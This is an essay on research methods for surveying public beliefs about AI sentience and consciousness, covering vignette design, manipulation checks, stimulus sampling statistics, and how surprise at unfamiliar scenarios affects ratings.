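The AIMS figure is far lower than the Polish one, even though the choice of system should have had the opposite effect. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient must also think that some sentient AI exists, so a question about "any AI" should get at least as many yeses as a question about ChatGPT. Part of the gap may arise because sentience is a narrower property than consciousness, but most of it is probably because saying "yes" takes more conviction than moving a rating off the bottom of a scale.

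The date of a survey has mattered less than one would expect. ChatGPT appeared between the first two AIMS waves, but the share of respondents who believed that sentient AI already exists barely changed over three waves, from 18% to about 20% to 17%. Across the whole survey, the Sentience Institute found significant changes between 2021 and 2023 in only 9 of 93 comparisons. However, AI systems have improved a great deal since the last of these waves, and many more people have now heard a lot about chatbots. The 2024 figures are therefore a baseline, and measuring today's opinion requires a new survey, preferably one that repeats the old question word for word alongside any better one the researcher has designed.

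## Writing scenarios that vary one thing at a time

When respondents are asked about ChatGPT, they have to decide what ChatGPT is like. A vignette describes the AI in more detail, but readers still make assumptions about what it leaves out, as they did when they inferred Corion's autonomy from its moods.

### A description of feelings changes more than feelings

The Corion experiments, four studies by Pauketat and colleagues with 2,702 American adults in all, show how large this problem can get. Texts about feelings alone produced the 37-point gap in perceived autonomy, a Cohen's d of 1.64. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

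In a separate experiment, describing only Corion's autonomy also changed how sentient people rated it. One group read that Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others, followed by an anecdote in which it drops its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other group read matching denials. The first group rated Corion about 30 points higher on sentience (d = 1.30).

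In the last two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, every reader learned whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, with all four combinations tested. Sentience still raised perceived autonomy, but the effect shrank to a d of roughly 0.4, and the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience shrank to about 0.25, so most of the spillover in the earlier experiments had come from not specifying the other trait.

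When the text described only sentience, people who read that Corion was sentient agreed more strongly that AI may be harmful (d = 0.32). When the text also specified whether Corion was autonomous, sentience had no detectable effect on perceived harm in either experiment, while autonomy raised it in both. Readers of the first version probably inferred from Corion's moods that it was autonomous, and found that threatening. A researcher who had used only that version would have reported that people find sentient machines threatening. Pauketat and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the different results, that news coverage had changed after the release of ChatGPT.

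The results for moral ratings were more consistent. Autonomy and sentience each made people agree more that AIs deserve decent treatment (d between about 0.2 and 0.4). But the two effects did not simply add together. In the largest experiment, the Corion with neither trait scored lowest, and the one with both did not score reliably higher than those with one. The effect of sentience on moral concern therefore depends on whether readers already think the system is autonomous, and a vignette that doesn't mention autonomy doesn't control what they assume.

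Stating the other trait is therefore worthwhile, but it has limits. Dafoe and colleagues found that adding background details to a vignette evens out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about less related matters. Specifying both traits can also make an AI hard to picture. When Pauketat and colleagues asked people in pilot studies what belongs to sentience, the answers included free will, human-like intelligence and being alive. Free will also came up under autonomy. If the two ideas overlap for respondents, a Corion that feels but cannot act for itself will seem odd, and the researchers concede that people find such a system harder to imagine than the other three.

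Dafoe and colleagues also suggest building a natural experiment into the story, so that chance decides which version of the feature occurs. For AI, the story might say that a company built two identical assistants and tossed a coin to decide which would get a component that produces feelings. Half the respondents judge the assistant with the component, and half judge the one without it. Respondents then have no reason to think that the assistant with feelings was more advanced to begin with. They may still think that feelings will make it start to want things and act on its own, but many researchers would count this belief about what feelings lead to as part of the effect they are studying. But the coin toss makes the story stranger and may turn respondents against the company.

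### What a manipulation check can show

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether the text changed the belief it was supposed to change. The Corion texts passed easily. Perceived autonomy averaged 75 among people who read that Corion was autonomous and 12 among those who read that it wasn't (d = 3.20), and the difference on the sentience check was nearly as large (d = 2.91).

Passing such a check rules out that most people skipped the text or that it was too subtle to notice, but it doesn't show whether other beliefs changed too. The sentience text passed its check, yet it also shifted perceived autonomy by more than half as much as perceived sentience. Pauketat and colleagues could see this only because they had also asked about autonomy. A study needs checks on the traits that should have stayed the same. These are more informative than the usual check, which a heavy-handed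 description will nearly always pass.

A manipulation check also can't distinguish belief from reading comprehension. People who have just read that Corion has "unlimited sensing capacities" can simply repeat the text when asked whether it can perceive with its senses. That group's average of 69 out of 100 suggests that many people stopped short of full agreement, but it doesn't show whether they doubted the story or just avoided the end of the scale.

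The placement of the checks can also affect people's answers. In the Corion experiments, people answered 18 questions about Corion's mind before any about morality, which may have encouraged them to connect the two. Moving the checks to the end avoids this, but then the moral answers can influence the checks. The cleanest solution is to test the text beforehand on separate people from the same population. Pauketat and colleagues ran such a pretest with 150 people. A researcher who extends it to every trait readers might infer can leave most of the checks out of the main study.

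### When readers don't accept the story

A stipulation is a fact that readers of a vignette are told to take as given. The strongest stipulations in this field come from the studies about Emma, which Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola report in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*. Across five preregistered experiments, 3,455 participants imagined AI systems that they could not tell apart from humans.

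Caviola described the main experiment in an interview on PRISM's podcast about machine consciousness, *A Future with Digital Minds*. More than 1,000 Americans imagined living in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on an hour-long video call. She was warm, a little shy at first, and talked about her life and dreams. After the call, they learned that she was an AI. They then rated from 0 to 100 to what extent Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have real feelings. By Caviola's rough figures, ChatGPT scored around 10, the ant around 45 and the human close to 100, with the chimpanzee slightly below the human.

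Six randomly assigned groups read different versions. Each version from the second to the fifth kept what came before and added something:

| Version of the story | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
|---|---|
| One video call | slightly above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she is conscious | between ChatGPT and the ant |
| Daily contact for a year and a strong bond | higher, but below the ant |
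| She is an exact digital copy of a human brain | very slightly below the ant |
| She has a lifelike robot body | level with the ant |
| She was a human friend whose neurons were gradually replaced by chips | above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

Comparing neighbouring rows shows the effect of each addition only when combined with everything already in the story. For instance, the robot body raised the rating of a system that experts had endorsed, that the reader was close to and that copied a human brain. Its effect might be larger or smaller for the Emma of the video call. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the features independently, as in the last two Corion experiments.

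The last version had the largest effect, but the cause of that effect is the least clear. In this version, Emma has been the reader's friend since childhood, was born human, chose the operation herself, reports feeling the same at every step, and keeps her biological body. Any of these details could have raised the rating. Caviola says this version was an attempt to push ratings as high as possible, and the design suits that aim, but we can't use the result to isolate the effect of gradual replacement.

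In the second version, every philosopher, neuroscientist and AI researcher agrees that Emma definitely has real feelings, yet readers on average still rated her as having less feeling than an ant. Some readers may have accepted that the experts agree but concluded that the experts are wrong. Only these readers gave the kind of answer the researchers wanted. Others may have found such agreement unbelievable and answered as if only a few enthusiasts held the view. Still others may have taken "real feelings" to mean the kind that living bodies have, which would make expert opinion about an AI irrelevant.

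The same doubt affects the brain copy. A low rating could express a considered view that even an exact digital copy of a brain would feel nothing. It could also come from a reader who doesn't believe that anyone could copy a brain exactly, and who pictured a good imitation and rated that instead.

Researchers can measure how often people miss or disbelieve a stipulation by adding a few questions after the rating. Asking "According to the story, what do experts think about Emma?" identifies people who missed the stipulation, and asking "If scientists announced this in 2100, how likely is it that the copy would really be exact?" identifies those who read it but didn't believe it. Researchers can also ask about something that the stipulation implies but the text doesn't mention, such as whether Emma would recognise the mother of the person whose brain was copied, because anyone who says no is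 not imagining an exact copy.

Dropping the people who fail these questions undoes the random assignment. Readers who accept that a brain can be copied are probably more open to AI minds in general, so comparing only them with everyone in another group would exaggerate the effect of the copy. It is safer to keep everybody and adjust the result. Suppose the brain-copy text raises the average rating by 6 points, 40% of its readers accept that the copy is exact, and nobody in the comparison group imagines such a copy. If the text changed the ratings only of those who accepted it, the effect among them was 6 / 0.4 = 15 points. That assumption could be wrong, because a reader who rejects the copy may still be impressed by the technology and give a higher rating. Even so, publishing both numbers and the share of readers who accepted the story is much more informative than publishing the 6 points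 alone.

This doesn't mean the Emma ratings are wrong. If many people don't believe in an exact copy when they read about one, they may not believe a company that announces one either, and that is useful to know. But it doesn't show that people think exact copies have no feelings. The averages also describe few individuals well, because *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports that many people rated the more advanced systems very low and many others very high.

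### What one word carries with it

Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, examined a story with the opposite stipulation, that a being is *not* conscious. Philosophers have long argued about "zombies", imaginary beings that are physically identical to us and behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. This definition rules out the rotting flesh and shuffling of film zombies, but Fischer and Sytsma wanted to know whether the word still makes people think of them.

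Fischer and Sytsma had respondents read that scientists scan a person and build an exact physical duplicate, molecule by molecule. It behaves just like the original, but inside it "all is dark". Half the respondents read about a "zombie" and half about a "duplicate", in otherwise identical text. They then rated statements about the being from 1 ("totally disagree") to 7 ("totally agree"). After strict attention and comprehension checks, 247 of 638 people remained, but the researchers report that the exclusions did not affect their key findings.

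The average rating on three statements about consciousness was clearly above the midpoint of the scale for the duplicate, but could not be distinguished from the midpoint for the zombie (d = 0.50 between the two). Among the 188 people who firmly accepted that the being had a normal brain and behaved normally, 40% denied that a "zombie" would have an inner mental life, compared with 20% for a "duplicate". People who read "zombie" were also somewhat more inclined to give the being typical traits of film zombies, such as a lifeless face, even though the story had ruled them out.

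Fischer and Sytsma attribute this to how people process words with several related meanings. In a sample of ordinary American English, more than 80% of uses of "zombie" had the film meaning. The word therefore calls up a cluster of features (attacks people, rots, moves slowly, feels nothing) before the reader has taken in the context. The philosophical story requires the reader to keep one of these features and discard most of the others. Because the features usually occur together, each helps keep the rest active, and readers never quite get rid of the irrelevant ones.

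The ambiguity of "all is dark inside" could also explain some of the results. An earlier test by Fischer and Sytsma showed that people can take the phrase to mean that someone is full of bad thoughts and feelings. Readers of the "duplicate" version may have pictured a gloomy person, whereas the word "zombie" made it clear that the creature had no conscious experience. In that case, the word clarified the scenario, as a good stipulation should. But this can't explain the lifeless faces, so at least part of the effect seems to come from the films.

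In the "duplicate" version, only about a fifth of readers accepted the intended stipulation. The others saw a living body that behaved normally and would not deny it an inner life, even though the story suggested it was dark inside. Readers of the Emma story, by contrast, denied feelings to a system that the story strongly implied was conscious. Many people may treat a living body as the best evidence of a mind and let it outweigh what a vignette tells them. The Emma who kept her biological body was also rated highest, which would fit this idea. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter, but a researcher can easily test it by stating explicitly whether the body in the story is biological and varying that at random.

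Few surveys about AI use the word "zombie", but "robot", "companion" and "digital mind" have associations of their own, and so do a woman's first name and the pronoun "she". The simplest precaution is to give respondents otherwise identical scenarios, with a random half reading "program" and the other half reading "companion". The difference between the two groups' answers shows how much the label contributes.

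A longer portrayal can do the same on a larger scale. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans without expertise in AI to four groups in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*. Three groups each watched a different video about large language models, all under five minutes long. One video explained that the models predict the next word, another gave tips for using them as tools, and the third presented them as companions and compared talking to them with talking to a close friend who truly cares. The fourth group watched nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable the models are of 40 things, from doing computations to feeling love.

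The companion video raised the average rating across all 40 capacities to 3.37, compared with 2.89 in the group that saw no video. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference (2.80 and 2.90). A study of this kind needs a group that gets no description, because without the no-video group, researchers could not have told whether the companion video had raised the ratings or the other two had lowered them.

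Chen and colleagues also checked whether respondents had merely repeated what was in the video. The average rating for the five capacities mentioned in the companion video rose by about a point, but the average for the other 35 also rose, from 2.66 to 3.05. Viewers had evidently inferred mental capacities that the video never mentioned, just as readers inferred autonomy from Corion's moods. Some may also have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for, which would raise those ratings too.

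The three videos had the same narrator, similar animations and similar lengths, which removed many accidental differences. But each portrayal had only one video. If the script of the companion video was unusually charming or pushy, the result reflects that script rather than companion portrayals in general.

### Writers who know the hypothesis

Researchers' expectations can also affect the results through their choice of script. Strickland and Suben (2012), in *Experimenter Philosophy*, tested this by having Yale undergraduates act as experimenters and write new test sentences modelled on those about Acme Corporation. Some sentences attributed a feeling and others a mental state without feeling. One group of students had learned to expect that the non-feeling sentences would sound more natural, and the other group had learned to expect the opposite. Other people then rated how natural the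 sentences sounded, and the ratings differed depending on which group had written them.

This could have happened without any cheating by the students. Anyone writing a sentence chooses among dozens of verbs and situations, and a writer who expects the sentence to sound odd has little reason to look for a more natural version. A researcher with a theory to defend also has far more at stake than the students did.

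The most direct remedy is to have people who don't know the hypothesis write the vignettes. But instructions such as "write ten stories about an AI that suffers and ten about an AI that doesn't" reveal most of the hypothesis. One way to avoid this is to have several writers each produce everyday situations involving an AI system, with no instructions about minds. Someone other than these writers prepares a sentence such as "The system feels discomfort when this happens", and the researcher inserts it into a random half of the copies. This prevents anyone who knows the hypothesis from choosing the situations.

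### Counting stories as well as people

Blind writers prevent stories from leaning in the expected direction, but a story may still, by chance, have a likeable character or an infuriating customer. If a condition consists of a single story, that accident affects every respondent in the condition. A study therefore needs many stories per condition, and its analysis has to treat them as a sample from a larger set of possible stories, just as it treats respondents as a sample from a larger population.

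Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people show more moral concern for AI systems that complain than for ones that don't, and that in truth it makes no difference on average. Ratings run from 1 to 7. For incidental reasons, the average ratings of different stories vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Different people's ratings of the same story vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. There are 500 people in each condition, each of whom reads one story. With k different stories per condition, the standard error of the difference between the two conditions is

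√(2 × 0.5² / k + 2 × 1.5² / 500).

An analysis that counts only people leaves out the first term, so it gives a standard error of 0.095 no matter how many stories there are. Researchers who rely on it will often mistake a difference between stories for a difference between conditions.

| Stories per condition | Correct standard error | How often the people-only analysis finds a "significant" difference |
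|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 44% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 18% |

The last column should read 5%, the usual false alarm rate. Recruiting more people raises the rate further, to 93% with one story and 5,000 people per condition. The correct standard error is still 0.71, but the analysis calculates an even smaller one than before, so chance effects of the particular story are more likely to appear significant.

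As the table shows, writing more stories isn't enough if the analysis ignores the differences between them. The simplest correct method is to average the ratings for each story and compare those averages between the two conditions, so that the sample size is the number of stories. For more complicated designs, a mixed-effects model serves the same purpose by estimating the variation between people and between stories at the same time. Neither method works with only one story per condition, because a single story can't show how much stories vary.

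Matched versions are more efficient than separate stories. If each story appears once with the complaint and once without it, the likeable character is in both conditions, so the character's effect cancels out. The complaint may still matter more in some stories than in others. If its effect varies across stories with a standard deviation of 0.3, ten matched stories give a standard error of about 0.13, slightly smaller than with fifty unmatched stories per condition.

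The Corion texts were matched in this way, which avoids the worst of the problem. But all 2,702 people read about the same assistant, so the reported margins of error cover how results might vary with other Americans, not with other assistants. Finding out whether a therapy chatbot or a warehouse robot would produce the same pattern would require further stories.

Researchers who treat stories as a sample also have to ask what population the sample represents. They can't draw at random from all possible AI stories, because no list of them exists. The best substitute is to decide in advance what range to cover, for example five kinds of system in four kinds of situation, and to have blind writers write stories for every combination. The conclusions then apply to that range, and a critic who thinks it is too narrow can see what to add.

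## How surprise at an unfamiliar scenario enters the rating

Using many stories by writers blind to the study's hypothesis keeps one odd character or setting from deciding the result. But if readers find nearly every story about a suffering AI system odd, using more stories won't separate the effect of the oddness from the effect of the suffering. To judge how much this distorts the ratings, we need to know what surprise is and how it could change the number a respondent picks.

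### What psychologists mean by surprise

Most accounts of surprise start from a mismatch between what a person expects and what they observe. According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, surprise requires this mismatch and novelty does not. Someone who has never thought about how customer-service software behaves may find the Iris story new without finding that it contradicts anything. Ruth is almost certain that machines can't feel, so a machine in pain would violate her expectation. *Approach and Avoidance During Routine Behavior and During Surprise* describes a model in which surprise interrupts whatever the person is doing (in a survey, answering the question) and makes them analyse the unexpected event.

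Researchers have tried to put numbers on surprise, but *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) lists ten formal measures, and they don't all capture the same quantity. Shannon surprise depends only on how improbable the event seemed beforehand:

surprise = −log₂ P(event).

Shannon surprise depends on how unlikely someone thought an event was. It is 1 bit for an event they thought 50% likely and about 4.3 bits for one they thought 5% likely. Bayesian surprise measures how much the event changes their beliefs. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance that a phone company's software will say it is hurt. If it does, the Shannon surprise is about 4.3 bits. But if Ruth decides that a programmer wrote the line as a joke, her belief about machine feelings doesn't change, and the Bayesian surprise for that belief is zero.

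An event isn't surprising just because it's improbable. *What Makes Something Surprising?* uses its own abstract as an example. Readers had no reason to expect it to have exactly 190 words, but nobody is surprised to learn that it does.

Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, propose that felt surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. Margaret Thatcher's death surprised few people because she was old and in poor health. Michael Jackson's death was harder to explain, but people who knew about his injuries and self-medication would have found it less surprising.

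In an earlier experiment, reported in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do* (Foster and Keane, 2013), 40 students rated how surprising the endings of nine short stories were, from 1 to 7. In one story, Rebecca goes for a swim at the beach and then notices that her skin has turned red or, in another version, turquoise. Endings that people can readily explain, like the red skin, averaged 3.92, and endings like the turquoise skin averaged 5.73.

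Turquoise skin is also rarer than sunburn, so a theory based on probability predicts the same difference. The other half of the experiment provides more distinctive evidence. Some students wrote an explanation for the ending before rating it, while the rest answered simple comprehension questions. Those who explained the endings found them less surprising (4.40 compared with 5.27), although explaining an event doesn't make it more common. The probability theory could account for this result if thinking of a cause makes an event *seem* more likely, but Foster and Keane point out that nobody would have had a reason to run the test based on that theory.

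If this account is right, how surprising a story is depends on what the reader is trying to explain. Anyone who knows that chatbots learn from human writing can easily explain why a chatbot said it was hurt, but it is much harder to explain how it could have been hurt. A reader can therefore find Iris's statement unremarkable but be astonished at the idea that Iris felt pain, and a respondent who calls the story surprising might be referring to the statement or to the pain.

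### From surprise to a number

Surprise most obviously affects the rating when someone like Omar gives a lower one because the story sounds bizarre to him. This may happen because surprise feels bad at first. *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise* cites research in which people who broke a stereotype, such as an Asian person with a southern accent, were less popular than people who fitted it. If the same discomfort affects survey answers, a complaining chatbot will get less sympathy than it otherwise would. But people can dislike something and still believe it feels pain, so this is a better reason to expect low ratings of moral concern than low ratings of pain.

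Other respondents may be unsure how to judge the story and choose the middle of the scale. This raises the average if most of them would otherwise have said no and lowers it if most would have said yes.

A striking case can also draw exaggerated answers. Someone who reads about a chatbot begging its owner not to delete it may be struck enough to answer 7, when they would have answered 5 after reading a dry description of the same system. Someone who finds the scene ridiculous may answer at the other end of the scale.

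Suppose surprise shifts every answer by one point on a seven-point scale. Its effect depends on the route and on what the respondent would otherwise have said:

| Effect of surprise | A judgement of 2 becomes | A judgement of 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Marking down | 1 | 5 |
| Retreat to the midpoint | 3 | 5 |
| Exaggeration | 1 | 7 |

Many ratings of 1 could therefore come from marking down or from exaggeration. Surprise can also distort the difference between two groups. Suppose one text would average 2 and the other 6 without surprise, and both are equally surprising. Marking both down equally leaves the difference at 4 points, retreat toward the midpoint shrinks it to 2, and exaggeration toward the ends of the scale stretches it to 6. The common assumption among researchers that surprise makes people underrate AI minds is justified only if marking down is the main way surprise affects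 ratings.

### The corporation and the burrito

The tendency to give unfamiliar scenarios lower ratings is easiest to study when respondents rate oddness directly, as they did in Knobe and Prinz's 2008 experiments on Acme Corporation. In one experiment, people rated ten sentences that attributed mental states to the company on a seven-point scale from "sounds weird" to "sounds natural". "Acme Corp. believes that its profit margin will soon increase" averaged 6.6, while "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain" averaged 2.7. The five sentences about beliefs, intentions and similar states had average ratings from 5.2 to 6.6, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 for the five about states that philosophers usually regard as conscious experiences.

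Knobe and Prinz took this gap as evidence that ordinary people have a concept of consciousness, since people without one would have no reason to treat the two kinds of sentence differently.

In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery tested whether a similar gap would appear with sentences that don't mention mental states. They had 22 students rate ten sentences about behaviour. Half described things companies do, such as suing a competitor, and half described things only individuals do. "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" received an average rating of 1.2. Another 51 students rated Knobe and Prinz's original sentences on the same scale.

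| Sentence about Acme Corporation | Average |
|---|---|
| is building a new factory | 6.7 |
| is suing GenCorp | 6.2 |
| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | 5.8 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.0 |
| has insomnia | 2.0 |
| is getting depressed | 1.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
| is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2 |

Across all the behaviour sentences, those suited to companies averaged 4.9 points higher than those suited to individuals, while the two kinds of mental state differed by only 3.6 points. A large gap on this scale is therefore not in itself evidence that respondents used a concept of consciousness.

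Sytsma and Machery suggest that people find it weird to attribute joy or pain to a company because it can't do what joyful or suffering individuals do, such as laugh or wag a tail. Someone with no concept of consciousness could give low ratings for this reason. Knobe and Prinz classify the "sudden urge" sentence as describing an experience, but its average rating was 2.4 points higher than that of the sentence about pain. This fits Sytsma and Machery's explanation, because a company can act on an urge to advertise but can't scream in pain.

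However, the burrito sentence doesn't show that surprise lowered the ratings for pain. Companies have no mouths, so a student who gave that sentence a 1 may have applied the concept of eating correctly. Falsehood and oddness often go together, but they are different. "The Moon weighs more than my aunt" is true and very odd, whereas "Acme was founded in 1974" sounds natural even if the company dates from 1975. A weirdness rating mixes the two. The low rating for pain could mean that people think companies aren't conscious, that they think companies have no bodies to hurt, or that they had never heard anyone say a company was in pain.

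#### The word "feeling"

Knobe and Prinz had a better comparison, which kept the company and the emotion the same. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3, but "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" averaged 1.9, and the ratings for regret dropped similarly. Differences between companies and people can't explain these drops.

But the sentences differ in more than the word "feeling", because only the sentence without it says what Acme is upset *about*. Sytsma and Machery moved the extra phrase to the other sentence, and the large gap disappeared. The "feeling" sentences now scored slightly higher, although neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the two experiments gives all four versions of each sentence:

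| | With "about the ruling" or "decision" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| is upset | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| is feeling upset | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| regrets | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| is feeling regret | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Sytsma and Machery concluded that the missing phrase could account for Knobe and Prinz's result. That goes a little too far, because they had reversed the imbalance between the sentences without removing it, and "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a sentence. In the combined table, adding "feeling" lowers the rating by about 1.3 points on average, and leaving out the phrase lowers it by about 2.1. The comparison is rough because two different groups of people supplied the ratings, although if one group rated everything higher by a constant amount, that difference would cancel out of these averages. Both changes seem to matter, but leaving out the phrase, which has nothing to do with consciousness, matters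 more.

For a third experiment, Sytsma and Machery wrote a properly matched pair. A stockbroker tells investors that depression is a decrease in activity in response to a bad situation, which gives time to reflect on mistakes. He explains that because cash is low, Acme's departments have stopped their projects to reflect on their mistakes. He concludes either that "Acme Corporation is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". The 48 students gave the two conclusions average ratings of 4.1 and 4.0. With so few students, the study could have missed an effect of nearly a point, but it rules out drops close to the three points that Knobe and Prinz found.

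Both averages are almost exactly at the midpoint, labeled "intermediate". Sytsma and Machery suspect that the students took the speech as a technical redefinition of "depressed" and weren't sure whether to accept it. If so, this is an example of the retreat to the midpoint.

The speech may also have made the claim sound much less odd, since "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" averaged only 1.9 without it. That fits Foster and Keane's account, because the speech gave readers an explanation. But the explanation also changed the meaning of "depressed" from a mood to a business condition, so the higher rating doesn't show that anyone credited Acme with more feeling. A researcher who makes an AI vignette less surprising by explaining why the system says it is sad may also change what readers take "sad" to mean.

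### The enchanted chair

Another of Knobe and Prinz's experiments seems to count against surprise as an explanation. People read about a chair that a powerful sorceress has given a mind. The chair thinks, makes plans and requests, and complains when people don't carry out its requests properly. On average, people answered 5.6 out of 7 when asked whether the chair can feel happy or sad, and 1.8 when asked the same question about Acme Corporation.

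A talking chair is far stranger than any company, so strangeness alone doesn't make people deny feelings. The question was also directly about feelings, so the low rating for Acme can't be only a reaction to an odd-sounding sentence. Knobe and Prinz concluded that something doesn't have to resemble a human body for people to grant it feelings. They suggested that people may instead resist attributing feelings to anything composed of other agents, as a company is. Sytsma and Machery reply that the chair, unlike Acme, is an individual that behaves like one, and that most readers will assume it can show the usual signs of happiness and sadness.

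The chair is much weaker evidence against the view that surprise depends on how hard something is to explain. The story explains the chair's feelings by saying that a sorceress gave it a mind, and people who have read fairy tales are used to accepting such explanations. Acme's feelings had no such explanation. By Foster and Keane's standard, the chair's feelings may therefore be *less* surprising than the company's, so its higher rating would fit the view that surprise lowers ratings. An enchanted company would be a better test. If people still denied that it had feelings, the lack of an explanation could not be the reason.

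Stories about AI systems contain strange events, as fairy tales do, but readers judge them by what they think real machines can do. Someone who can't imagine how a component could produce feelings may find that "a new component gives it feelings" explains nothing.

### Impure or merely weird

Moral psychologists have had a similar argument about oddness and have collected more data on it. Some think that people judge impure acts, such as incest or drinking urine, differently from harmful ones. In a well-known set of experiments, people thought poisoning a coworker's coffee was much less wrong if it was an accident, but that washing your mouth out with urine was only slightly less wrong if it was an accident. Other studies found that people condemn harmful acts more strongly when there is more harm, whereas for impure acts the amount makes little difference.

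In 2015, Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney objected that the scenarios differed in more than purity. Sweetman and McManus report in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent* that Gray and Keeney found typical impure acts to be both weirder and less severe than typical harmful ones. When they controlled for weirdness and severity, an act's weirdness predicted how people judged the offender's character better than whether the act was harmful or impure.

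The obvious test is to make harmful acts weird too, as Boots (2025) did in *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* with acts such as throwing a microwave at a cow. In a pilot study, 176 people rated acts for harm, impurity and weirdness. Boots used their ratings to choose weird harmful acts that were about as harmful as the ordinary harmful acts and about as weird as the impure ones. Another 314 people then read a small or a large version of each act, such as punching one person or 20 people, and rated how wrong it was from 1 to 100.

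| Kind of act | Small dose | Large dose | Effect of dose (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 68.5 | 80.2 | 0.39 |
| Weird harm | 72.7 | 81.9 | 0.27 |
| Impurity | 73.4 | 75.3 | 0.02 |

The dose mattered nearly as much for weird harm as for ordinary harm, which suggests that weirdness was not the main reason people ignored the dose in other cases. The effect was somewhat smaller for weird harm, and the difference was statistically significant, so weirdness may have played a minor part. But small doses of weird harm already had higher ratings than small doses of ordinary harm, which left less room for an increase.

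Boots included no impure acts that weren't weird, because critics regard weirdness as an inseparable part of impurity. The study therefore shows the effect of adding weirdness to harm, but not of removing it from impurity. The same problem arises with AI. Researchers can easily write an odd story about an ordinary feeling in a human, but they may be unable to write a story about a suffering machine that sceptics don't find odd.

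Sweetman and McManus tried to make the scenarios as ordinary as possible. In one pair, someone leaving a subway car either pulls the emergency brake (harmful) or farts (impure), on purpose or by accident. An earlier study with 14 pairs of this kind had found no significant difference between harmful and impure acts in how much intent mattered. But simulations showed that 14 pairs gave at most a 25% chance of detecting a small effect, however many people took part. So Sweetman and McManus wrote 56 more pairs and analysed the answers of 226 people.

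Intent mattered about half a point more for harmful acts than for impure ones on a seven-point scale (d = 0.27). The impure acts still seemed weirder (d = 0.40), despite the effort to match them. Adjusting for weirdness reduced the difference in how much intent mattered from 0.49 to 0.39 points, which was still statistically significant, so weirdness doesn't explain all of it. Gray and Keeney were right that the impure scenarios were weirder, and better-matched scenarios do seem to produce smaller differences.

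These studies don't show how much surprise affects ratings of AI, because they measured how wrong an act seemed, not what anyone feels. They did find that intent affected an act's weirdness rating (d = 0.94) much more than impurity did. For example, people evidently find farting in a crowded subway car weirder when it's done on purpose. Researchers therefore can't simply subtract weirdness from the rating, because it depends partly on the same facts that people use to make the moral judgement.

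### Cause, consequence or by-product

The same may be true of AI. Suppose 200 people read the Iris story, rate whether Iris felt pain, and say how surprising they found it, both from 1 to 7:

| | Surprise | Rating of pain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 6 | 2 |
| 100 people | 3 | 4 |

The average rating is 3, and people who are more surprised give lower ratings. To remove the effect of surprise, a researcher might estimate what the average rating would be if everyone had a surprise level of 3, which gives 4. Whether this adjustment is an improvement depends on why surprise and low ratings are correlated.

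If surprise causes the lower ratings, the correction works. In that case, everyone's conceptual judgement is 4, but half of them took off two points because the story seemed so bizarre. Like Omar, they would have answered differently if the story had been less peculiar.

If surprise is a *consequence* of the judgement, the correction makes the result worse. The people who answered 2, like Ruth, think that machines can't feel, so a story that suggests otherwise surprises them. Their true average is 2, and the researcher has replaced it with the view of people who disagree with them.

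*Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* links greater confidence in a belief to greater surprise when the belief proves wrong. Developmental psychologists use surprise to study what babies believe, measuring it by how long the babies look at an unexpected event. A survey respondent's astonishment at a machine in pain is likewise evidence about what the respondent thinks of machines.

Surprise can also be a by-product of what respondents imagine, with no effect of its own on the rating. Suppose the people who answered 2 have never used a chatbot and imagine Iris as a recorded voice reading out menu options. They rate it low because a recording can't feel, and they are surprised because recordings don't usually complain about insults. Telling them that such complaints are common would reduce their surprise, but they would still be thinking of a recording and would still answer 2. The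 correction would be wrong here too. The researcher would need to change what they imagine, perhaps by describing Iris more fully.

The table looks the same in all three cases, so the correlation between surprise and ratings can't show which case is true. Different cases could also be true of different people in the same survey, or all three could be true of one person. To find out how much surprise lowers ratings, researchers have to vary how surprising the story is without changing what readers believe about the system.

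### When AI stops being unfamiliar

Unfamiliarity also fades, which makes it harder to interpret changes in public opinion. According to Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026. If surprise lowers people's ratings, average ratings could rise as people get used to chatbots, even if nobody's concept of consciousness changes.

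As a rough illustration, suppose that using chatbots removes a surprise reaction that had lowered a person's rating by one point on a seven-point scale. If the share of people who use chatbots rose by 16 percentage points, the national average would rise by 0.16 points. If the average had risen by half a point over the same period, new users' fading surprise would explain about a third of the increase. The total effect could be larger, since people also get used to chatbots through friends and the news, and existing users may still be getting used to them.

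The same problem affects comparisons between age groups. In the 2026 survey, 57% of adults under 50 said they used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. If younger people rate ChatGPT as more conscious, they may have a different view of what consciousness requires, or they may find talking software less strange.

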